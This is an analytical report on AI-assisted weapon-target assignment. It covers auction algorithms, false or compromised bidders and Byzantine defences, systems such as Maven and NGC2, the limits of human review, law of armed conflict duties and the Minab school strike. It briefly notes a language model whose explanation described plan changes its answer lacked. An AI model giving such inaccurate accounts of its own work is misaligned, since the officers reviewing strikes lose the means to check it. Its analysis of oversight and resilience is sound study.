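The next two flights went better, after the team had fixed the software fault and checked the repair in simulations that included the real hardware. On 19 February 2021, four bombs divided several targets among themselves, including one that appeared during the flight, and hit them at coordinated times (AFRL, 2021). On 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent them a new high-priority target in flight. Two bombs struck one target together, and two others struck separate targets at coordinated times (AFRL, 2021).

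These flights are evidence that bombs can divide targets in the air, but they provide little evidence of reliability. Bombs on the same flight had the same software and faced the same conditions, so the 12 bombs count as closer to three independent trials than to 12. AFRL's announcements give no hit rates or comparison with ordinary bombs aimed before release. AFRL cancelled planned flights with a decoy missile and moved the work to Colosseum, a test environment that combines simulation with real equipment. At the time of the first flight, AFRL had no plan to put the technology into service on this bomb.

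### Decoys that draw bids

An enemy can also cause mistaken bids deliberately, most simply with decoys. Suppose a force has 20 rockets with an 80 per cent kill probability and faces ten launchers. Firing two at each would destroy 9.6 launchers on average. If the enemy adds 20 decoys that nobody can tell from launchers, the force can fire one rocket at each of 20 of the 30 objects, which destroys 5.3 launchers on average and leaves it with no rockets.

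Decoys also distort the choice between firing and waiting. In the earlier example, the battery had one rocket left and might need it tonight for a target worth 30 points. If that target has a one in four chance of appearing, keeping the rocket is worth 6 points. Firing at a launcher seems worth 8, so the software fires. But if only one apparent launcher in three is real, firing is worth 2.7, and the battery should wait.

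To account for decoys, the software can multiply a target's value by the chance that it is real. That chance is hard to estimate because the enemy builds decoys to look like valuable targets, so the objects that attract the highest bids may include more decoys than the rest. Before committing a scarce missile, the software could check the target with a different type of sensor, since a decoy that fools a camera may not fool a radar. But a real launcher may leave during the time this check takes.

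### Bidders that win tasks and don't do them

A compromised bidder is one that an enemy controls or has fed false information. It may promise to do a task and then not do it. A faulty bidder can do the same by accident.

The usual statistics may not show the damage. In *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, a study partly funded by the US Air Force and DARPA, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025) point out that a list of open tasks can stay short while tasks keep failing, because tasks leave the list when their deadlines pass. If ten strike requests arrive each hour and each expires after 40 minutes, the list averages fewer than seven requests even if none is ever carried out. Commanders therefore also need to see how many requests have expired.

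*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation, based on San Francisco taxi records, in which one compromised vehicle could destabilise a fleet with 35 honest ones. The vehicle reported false positions to attract passengers, then never picked them up. The fleet was barely large enough to keep up with demand, so it had little capacity to recover.

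The researchers' defence scored each vehicle on whether its reported position was credible and whether it completed its pickups, then removed those with bad scores. Position checks identified some compromised vehicles early. Pickup records took longer but identified vehicles whose false positions were harder to spot, and using both methods worked best.

Planning further ahead helped only after the removals. Before that, the planner's simulations assumed that every vehicle would do its job, so it assigned passengers to vehicles that would never come. With a ten-minute planning horizon, the fleet sometimes failed to recover even after the removals, but a 20-minute horizon made it stable. In a test with 49 honest vehicles and a 30-minute horizon, the planner did better than a simpler method.

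Compromised bidders would be harder to identify in a military system. The simulated system could check whether each passenger got a ride, but a commander often can't see whether a missile hit. A battery that misses because of jamming can look much like one that an enemy controls, and permanently removing a jammed battery would weaken the force. The study also assumed that compromised vehicles never did any of their tasks and couldn't take new identities.

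### How many false bidders an auction can withstand

A single malicious bidder can make the standard consensus-based bundle algorithm fail. Wang, Hudack and Mou, in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, a 2021 paper with a co-author at AFRL, explain that false bids can stay in the other units' tables after the bidder has gone. In their simulation, the honest units then won no tasks, and the auction never recovered.

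The revised auction makes every unit bid again in each round, so old bids don't persist. It recovered as soon as the malicious bidder left, and on ordinary problems it achieved almost exactly the same total reward as the original. But it made no progress while the malicious bidder was present, so somebody still had to find and remove that bidder.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, consider what to do when false bidders can't be identified. Suppose four suppliers make offers worth 8, 7, 5 and 4 points, one of the offers is worthless, and the requester can take only one. Always taking the highest guarantees nothing, since that may be the false one. The best guarantee comes from choosing at random, with these probabilities:

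| Offer | Chance of choosing it | Contribution to the average if the offer is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 27% | 2.14 |
| 7 | 31% | 2.14 |
| 5 | 43% | 2.14 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

Whichever offer is false, the requester gets at least 4.27 points on average. But if all the offers are real, the average is 6.4 instead of 8. Few commanders would want to justify picking a weapon by lottery, especially one that favoured the weaker offers. If the requester can take two offers and add their values, it doesn't need a lottery, because at most one offer is false and taking the top two guarantees at least 7 points.

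Like most methods for reaching agreement without a central auctioneer, the method requires a limit on the number of false bidders. In the classic version of that problem, units that can't prove who sent a message can agree reliably only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, which is at most four of 15. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer note that some methods, under stronger assumptions, tolerate any number below half, or up to seven of 15. DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office asks DICE applicants to state the limit for their own designs.

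However, the units can agree on a false bid. All 15 can agree that the battery bid 8 and won, even though none of them can check whether its rockets work. The limits also offer less protection if many units run the same software, because one flaw could compromise far more than a third of them at once.

Evidence from outside the messages can remove the limit in some cases. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) uses properties of the radio signal to judge which robots are legitimate. It proves that, under certain assumptions, honest robots can coordinate however many malicious ones are present. The paper covers coordination in general, not weapon auctions. Because the signal evidence is uncertain, designers have to choose between coordinating almost optimally and finishing the task quickly, which is difficult when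 the launcher is about to move.

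## How much a person decides when software proposes the pairing

A person who approves each assignment may stop a mistaken or false bid, depending on what they can see and how long they have to review it. Armed forces already use pairing software in war, but they publish little about how it ranks options, and most of the published numbers are about speed.

### The systems in use

In the 1990s the US Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) already used fixed rules to pair weapons with targets. *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes how the program checked each new target against a list of high-payoff types, paired it with a weapon and showed an amber warning if the missile would cross an air corridor. An operator pressed "OK", and a liaison officer at the air operations centre approved or refused the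 request. The designers planned a faster version that would require no action from the operator.

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines sensor data on one map, where computer vision marks possible targets. For each strike, an algorithm proposes and ranks the assets that could carry it out, though CSIS doesn't say what kind of algorithm it is. The user compares the assets by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike. Language models let users ask questions about the data and can help them develop courses of action. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region or field, use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

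The US Army is also introducing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of radios, computers and applications that share one pool of data. In its tests, AI models nominate targets from sensor data and a commander decides whether to order fire (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). A fire support officer sends the mission to the guns, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* reports that Palantir software allocated resources to each target in the first live-fire test, but doesn't describe the method.

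In June 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

The United States' NATO allies also use Maven. Israel has used Habsora ("the Gospel"), which generates lists of targets with colour-coded estimates of the harm to civilians and their property, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

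| System | What the software proposes | Pairing method | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFATDS | A weapon for each target | Fixed rules | The Army is replacing it |
| Maven | Targets, and a ranked list of assets to strike each one | A ranking algorithm of undisclosed type | In use in war |
| NGC2 | Targets, and resources for each one | Not public | Prototype, now going to more units |
| Agent Network | Options for commanders | AI agents; how they pair weapons is not public | Launched in June 2026 |
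| Habsora | Targets | Not public, if it pairs weapons at all | Used in war |

None of these public descriptions mentions bidding, so ACK, which DARPA designed as a decision aid, remains the clearest case of a marketplace. Maven's user can compare jets by flying time and fuel needed. The descriptions don't show whether the ranking also counts the harm of pulling a jet from its current mission, which a marginal-cost bid would measure.

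### What the speed trials measured

The best-known speed claim concerns Firestorm, software that the Army tried in an exercise series called Project Convergence. Osborn (2021), in *Pentagon Shapes Future War*, wrote that it could cut the time to find, identify and destroy an enemy from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The article is trade journalism, and Osborn does not give the number of trials or the hit rate, or say who measured the original 20 minutes. An artillery shell takes roughly a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away, so the whole process could take 20 seconds only at short range.

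The US Air Force has published more about its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, known as DASH. In the second experiment, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for an identified target. They watched crews work without help, then compared crews with and without the software. The third experiment, in September 2025, used American, Canadian and British operators and a broader task, in which they had to plan a whole course of action. It might combine a bomber's route with refuelling, jamming and cyber support. The first two columns of results come from Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*:

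| | DASH 2: choose a weapon | DASH 3: plan a course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time with software | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people alone | Not published | About 19 minutes |
| Quality with software | On a par with people | 97% of options viable, for the best tool |
| Quality for people alone | Not published | 48% of options viable |

The gap between 97 and 48 per cent is large, but the comparison favoured the software because it set the best of several tools against people in general. The best of several scores tends to be partly luck, for the same reason that the winning bid is usually too high. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training. One participant had two years' training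 and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets listing weapons and their kill probabilities. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software.

The experiment therefore tested planning with known kill probabilities, but in war those are among the least certain inputs. Operators had to add bad weather by hand because the simulation didn't fully include it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

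A later DASH experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected measurements during each run. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the tools helped but gives no performance figures.

There are even fewer figures for NGC2. At a test in autumn 2025, soldiers spent a week training a model to treat old vehicle hulks on a firing range as tanks, and a detection then led to a fire mission. When asked how much faster this was, Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said he had no measurement, according to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). The test used one target, and the soldiers roughly knew its position. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says that NGC2 shortens the kill chain but also gives no figures.

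The system had a harder test in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers took it to the Mojave Desert. According to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), troops liked its live tracking of their own positions and some of its AI applications, but equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The dropped connections matter because a ranking is of little use while the radio is down, even if the software can calculate it in ten seconds.

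CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That compares an exercise with a war, and communications and sensors had improved for two decades in between, so software doesn't explain the whole difference. But the difference is a hundredfold, so software could still have had a large effect.

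Independent test results would help to settle how much a person decides. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, lists neither Maven nor NGC2 among the defence-wide and Army programmes in its report for fiscal year 2025. This is partly because the NGC2 prototype reached its first division only as that year ended, and the Pentagon didn't order Maven to be made a formal acquisition programme until March 2026.

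### What the approver sees

In the launcher case, a screen might show a commander this:

| Rank | Option | Chance of success | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Battery, with drone | 72% | 8 minutes |
| 2 | Ship, with satellite | 57% | 15 minutes |

The commander can choose between the two, but the software has already made several other choices that don't appear on the screen. It may have left out the jet because of a fuel limit that somebody set last year. It favored firing the battery's rocket now over saving it, partly because of the value it used for the launcher. The kill probability it used may come from tests without jamming.

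An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, from the problem of software discarding options before a commander sees them. A commander with automation bias sees several targets and gives the recommended one too much weight. But even a perfectly sceptical commander can't choose a better option if the software has discarded it. Training people to question the list won't help with discarded options, but letting them search those options would.

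A designer could also show how close the choice was. With a rocket that works 80 per cent of the time, the battery stays ahead of the ship unless the drone's chance of keeping the launcher in view falls from 90 per cent to below 71 per cent. At 71 per cent, the battery's overall chance is about 0.57 (0.80 × 0.71), level with the ship's. An officer who sees clouds moving in could use that threshold, but a score of 72 alone would not show that the drone is the weak part of the chain.

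Users need training to know what a score leaves out. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, then in development. That may be enough time to learn the screens, but it leaves little to practise spotting a bad ranking.

An approval can also affect later recommendations. Joseph Welch, the official who leads NGC2, said that soldiers' responses to recommendations are "in itself a form of reinforcement training" for the models. If soldiers approve proposals out of habit, training a model on their responses may reinforce its mistakes.

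### The seconds available

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. A trade publication, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, claims that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, for about 20 problems. If people reviewed each item separately, the average time for each would be:

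| Rate | One approver | 20 approvers working in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 6,000 an hour | 0.6 seconds | 12 seconds |

The last row is the least realistic, because nobody needs to read all 300 solutions to one problem. At that rate, though, software will have to cut the 300 to a handful. The first row is misleading in the other direction, because a day's strikes may have taken months to prepare. Defense One (2026) describes a process in which, before a war plan exists, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, a specialist matches them with munitions and a lawyer advises the commander. For a fixed target such as a radar station, people may have spent hours on a strike that took seconds to order, though the facts may have changed since they checked them. People can't prepare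 this way for a mobile launcher that appeared ten minutes ago.

Average review times also don't show how long proposals wait for review. Suppose one officer needs two minutes to review a proposal, and 40 arrive each hour. The officer can review only 30, so ten are waiting after the first hour and 20 after the second. A proposal that arrives then waits 40 minutes, which is longer than many launchers stay in place. The headquarters could add a second reviewer or tell the first to spend 90 seconds on each proposal. It could also let the officer approve proposals in batches, which clears the queue at once, but the officer may then make a single decision about all 20 proposals instead of judging each one.

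Another way to remove the queue is to let the software act unless somebody objects. The officer in the example would still have two minutes for each of 30 proposals an hour, but the other ten would go ahead without review. The Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine, which says that humans currently initiate actions (Bloomberg, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, in The Straits Times). At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

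### Accepting and rejecting advice

Experiments on how people treat a machine's advice about targets have produced mixed results. In one set that the Houston Herald reported, participants identified targets and then heard an AI's opinion. When the AI disagreed, they reversed their decision at least 58 per cent of the time. The advice was random, so many of those reversals replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The effect was similar whether a robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and even plain text from a basic computer program had a strong influence.

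A larger study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite tendency. In two experiments, it tested a close replica of an AI system used in real targeting on 2,015 Israeli personnel. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, giving the software's advice too little weight, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion.

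The Israeli result deserves more weight for this question because its participants were military personnel using something close to real software. It still doesn't show how the same people would handle the two-hundredth proposal of a night shift. Explanations also help only if they are accurate, and in the German test of a language model as an assigner, the model's explanation described changes to the plan that its answer didn't contain.

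A high rate of rejection isn't evidence of good judgement either. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals are wrong:

| Approver | Wrong strikes stopped | Right strikes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejects half at random | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
| Checks carefully | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 |

A person who approves proposals at random overrules the software far more often than one who checks them carefully, and is much less useful. To tell the two apart, an armed force would have to run an exercise at wartime pace, plant known errors among the proposals, and count how many of the errors people catch.

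Outside an experiment, commanders also have careers to protect. The Modern War Institute argues that a commander who overrules the software and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed it can say they used the most advanced tool available. This would push officers to accept the software's proposals even if they privately distrust it.

### What software can add

People make many mistakes without software. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the options that people produced were viable, and Breaking Defense reports that participants forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure. Software that has correctly loaded a table of missile ranges can retrieve them reliably at any hour. It can also suggest a ship that an Air Force planner wouldn't have thought of, which was the main purpose of ACK.

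Software can also save people time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project that produced Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Welch similarly said that soldiers can reject false detections quickly because they no longer have to search the whole picture. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and a good foundation for her own work. Using imperfect plans this way is sensible, provided that people have time to finish them.

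The benefit to approvers depends on how commanders use the saved time. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, a staff could spend ten minutes checking it and still finish sooner, or it could produce 19 plans and check none of them. The tenfold rise in strikes that CSIS reports suggests commanders have used much of the gain to strike more targets. That may be right in a war, but it means trials where operators handled one problem at a time don't show how carefully they will review many.

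### When sensible awards add up badly

An approver who judges every proposal correctly can still miss their combined effect. Suppose a drone is watching a launcher worth 10 points an hour when the value of a radar ten minutes' flight away rises to 11. A program that compares only the two values sends the drone to the radar. If new data then lowers the radar's value to 9, the drone turns back, and repeated switches like this could leave it watching neither target for most of the hour.

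Counting the travel time fixes this. Over the next hour, staying is worth 10 points, while moving leaves 50 minutes at the radar, worth 11 × 50/60 = 9.2 points. The drone should move only if the radar is worth more than 12 points an hour. Setting a minimum time on each task can have a similar effect.

Reassignments can also spread from one service to another. For example, if a jet is reassigned from a radar to a new launcher, a ship may leave its convoy to cover the radar, and a drone may leave the road it was watching to cover the convoy. The person who approved the strike on the launcher may never learn that the road is no longer being watched. Such displacements do no harm in Bertsekas's auction, where the bids are only numbers in a computer, but they become real changes of course if each provisional winner starts moving before the bidding ends.

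Stocks can run out in the same unnoticed way. Suppose a force has 900 interceptors for a 90-day campaign, and ten missiles arrive each day. Each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a missile, so a second shot at the same missile cuts its chance of getting through from 20 per cent to 4. To an officer approving one engagement, the second shot looks well worth it:

| | Interceptors last | Missiles that get through in 90 days |
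| --- | --- | --- |
| One per missile | 90 days | 180 |
| Two per missile | 45 days | 18 in the first half, then 450 |

Two shots give by far the better result for 45 days, but by the end more than twice as many missiles have got through. If intelligence officers expect the attacks to stop within a month, two shots are right. The approver needs to see the stock, the rate of use and the expected length of the campaign, or the software has to subtract each interceptor's future value from the value of the shot. The problem is also practical. Military Times describes a perpetual shortage of expensive interceptors, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had revealed a need to plan operations using a 90-day picture of munitions, according to Defense One.

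Escalation is harder to put into the calculation. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in such software could lead it to recommend actions that cause unintended escalation. Software that works as designed could do so too. Suppose a coastal radar is worth 10 points because it guides anti-ship missiles, and the enemy also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. The formula counts the radar's role in guiding missiles but has no term for how the enemy's leaders will react to losing that warning. The officer who approves the strike may not know that the radar also provides it.

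Political leaders might see the pattern, but only when somebody briefs them. If briefings are six hours apart, 250 strikes happen between them at a rate of 1,000 a day, and 25 at a rate of 100 a day. If the other side also uses fast software, its response can begin before the first briefing.

### The flash crash comparison

People who worry about such chain reactions often point to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. An investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced it partly to one automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts. The program doing the selling matched its pace to trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and sold them on to one another, which raised the volume, so the program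 sold faster. In 14 seconds those traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped bring buyers back.

Assignment software could contain a similar loop. Strikes may provoke an enemy to fire, each launch reveals another launcher, and each launcher produces another proposal. A program that treats every new detection as a reason to strike would then speed up because of its own earlier strikes, much as the selling program did. The traders' rapid exchange of the same contracts also resembles drones repeatedly swapping tasks.

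A military chain reaction would spread more slowly than the comparison with financial markets suggests, except perhaps in cyber operations or automated air defence. Traders can sell a contract many times in a second, whereas a drone needs minutes to change position and a battery can fire each rocket only once. People also still approve strikes in the systems described here, and no public record shows a runaway cascade in weapon assignment.

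Comparing a failure of this software to the 2010 flash crash understates how much of the damage would last. Share prices recovered the same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a strike can't be undone. An exchange can also halt all its traders at once, while no authority can pause both sides of a war, and a force that pauses its own air defences may be hit while it waits. Pausing attacks is more practical. The software could stop proposing them after a set number until a senior commander has looked at the total, though a target such as a mobile launcher might drive away in the meantime.

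## Law and responsibility when software assigns the task

A strike can rank first on the software's list and still be illegal. Three duties in the law of armed conflict apply to almost every assignment of a weapon. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps attackers must take beforehand to spare civilians.

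Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander needn't wait for a weapon that would arrive after the target has left.

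The rule about means makes the choice of weapon a legal decision as well as a question of efficiency. In the earlier example of a launcher parked beside a village, the commander could use a large bomb or a small missile. A second missile makes two more plans possible:

| Plan | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bomb | 90% | 3 |
| One missile | 60% | 0.2 |
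| Two missiles at once | 84% | 0.4 |
| One missile, then another if the first misses | 84% | 0.28 |

If the launcher is important enough, three expected deaths might not be excessive, and using the bomb could be proportionate. Using it would be much harder to justify under Article 57 if there were time for the last plan, which cuts expected deaths by about nine-tenths and the chance of success by only six percentage points.

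If software discards the missiles and shows a lawyer only the bomb, the lawyer can judge whether the strike is proportionate, but not whether another available weapon would do less harm. The software has then removed information that the law requires planners to consider. Software could also improve compliance by finding combinations that a hurried staff would miss, but only if every bid includes an estimate of civilian harm.

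### Treaty and custom

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, Germany, Australia, Ukraine and Russia. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel hasn't joined. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that the main duties in Article 57 are customary. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions, but has disputed that the rule about choosing between targets is customary.

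This difference could matter in a coalition. Suppose a British army unit lists two equally important enemy launchers, one beside a village, and an American ship can strike only one of them. The treaty obliges the British officers to prefer the launcher away from the village. American officers might make the same choice, but their government doesn't accept that this rule binds them. Software that serves both forces would need to apply the stricter rule or keep track of which rules each participant follows.

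### When the requester doesn't know the method

In DARPA's marketplace, a supplier could offer an effect and keep its method secret. Suppose the army unit receives the offer "launcher disabled, 10 minutes, 70 per cent", and there is a clinic 150 metres from the launcher. A large bomb might wreck the clinic, but a small missile probably wouldn't. A cyber attack on the local power supply would leave the building standing but might switch off the clinic's equipment. The unit can't estimate the harm without knowing more about the method.

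One reply is that the supplier's commander knows the method and can judge the harm. Armies already divide the work this way to some extent, since an infantry officer who requests artillery support usually relies on specialists to calculate the danger from the blast. Article 57 also applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, so the supplier's commander cannot leave the whole judgement to the requester.

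But proportionality compares harm with advantage, and the supplier may know little about either the clinic or the launcher's importance. Each person would need information from the others:

| Person | Probably knows | Needs to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requester | What disabling the launcher would achieve, and what is nearby | The expected civilian harm, its area and its duration |
| Supplier's commander | How the method works and how it can fail | Who is near the launcher, and how much the launcher matters |
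| Approving commander | The effect that each supplier offers | The expected harm from each offer, including those the software rejected |

Even if every supplier's commander correctly judges that their own offer is proportionate, someone still has to compare the offers to find the least harmful. As with other side effects, either each offer has to state the expected harm, such as "no blast, power cut within one kilometre for two hours", or an officer with clearance to see every method has to compare them. Stating the harm would protect some secrets but not all, because a power cut without a blast obviously implies a cyber or electronic attack.

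### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may suggest targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. Both kinds need a legal review and must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

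Most autonomous systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces can use them. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The Department of Defense left unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and "systems that are not weapon systems" outside the directive. Software that only assigns tasks may fall under the last exclusion because it fires nothing. But the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed to operate them. A lawyer could argue that software connected to a battery's firing system is part of it. The 2023 text would probably apply like this:

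| What the software does | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Sends an unarmed drone to watch a road | Outside the directive |
| Lists weapons for a launcher, and an officer picks one | Outside it, or part of a semi-autonomous system |
| Orders the battery to fire at a launcher that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous if the software counts as part of the weapon system, so no senior review |
| Finds and strikes any launcher of a certain model | Autonomous if the software counts as part of the weapon system, so senior review unless an exemption applies |

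The last row follows from the definitions, under which an operator can select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but a general type of target doesn't count as a selected group.

In the third row, no person approves the choice of weapon, yet the senior review doesn't apply because a person chose the target. The directive's main test is who selects the target, while Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, which is the choice bidding software mainly makes. The directive's general requirement for human judgment would still apply to the third row, but it doesn't specify whether a person has to compare the available weapons.

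In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires tests of AI systems and makes commanders accountable for certain obligations, but the accountability clause concerns Americans' civil liberties and privacy, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for a strike on a village. Thirteen days after the deadline, Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive when describing current policy.

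CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should explicitly cover software that commands weapons. The directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, but officials still tend to apply it to drones and missiles. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close the gap in the last row of the table, but it wouldn't affect software that recommends a weapon to an officer or picks the weapon after an officer picks the target.

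A broader rule could require frequent reviews, because the Pentagon changes software far more often than it changes missiles. Under the directive, a substantial change to an approved system's algorithms or intended targets can require a new senior review. If that applied to assignment software, officials would have to decide whether a new table of target values counts as a substantial change. Reviewing every small adjustment would delay corrections, but exempting all adjustments would let officials change the values that determine which weapon goes where without a new review.

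The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of AI inside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but it doesn't cover AI that influences strikes from outside those systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates this gap when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

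### The Red Cross and the international talks

The ICRC, which set out its views in an April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, treats decision-support software separately from autonomous weapons. It says such software may inform people's decisions, but people must make the judgements that the law requires, with enough time and information to do so. For autonomous weapons, it wants binding rules, including bans on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on weapons that target people.

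If the ICRC's position were applied to bidding, software could collect offers and estimate the harm from each, but a person would still have to decide whether the harm was excessive and whether a less harmful weapon was feasible. An officer with 3.6 seconds per proposal couldn't make those judgements unless other people had made them earlier and the facts hadn't changed.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These talks work by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most want. The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, but they don't bind states. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, which covers military AI more broadly and affirms that international law applies to it. No treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons is in force. Human Rights Watch's *Opening statement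 to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered in Ireland's parliament in April, called for one.

Even a successful treaty might not cover most assignment software. If it defined autonomous weapons as the US directive does, as systems that select and engage targets without a person, it would leave out software that ranks weapons for an officer. The existing duties in Article 57 would still matter most for those systems.

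### The strike on the Minab school

The best-documented dispute over software's role in a strike concerns the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, which Tomahawk missiles hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later, a UN-backed inquiry reported more than 150 dead, and Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon investigation reported 123 children dead.

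The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval installation and had once been inside the military compound. Satellite images showed a wall between them by 2016, and the school had a website. But according to The New Indian Express' *Explained| How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the US targeting database still listed the site as military. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

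The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so the account of software's role comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarising Bloomberg, reports that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed a shortened schedule and cuts to staff who work to protect civilians. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike became public, the company built tools to look for such flaws.

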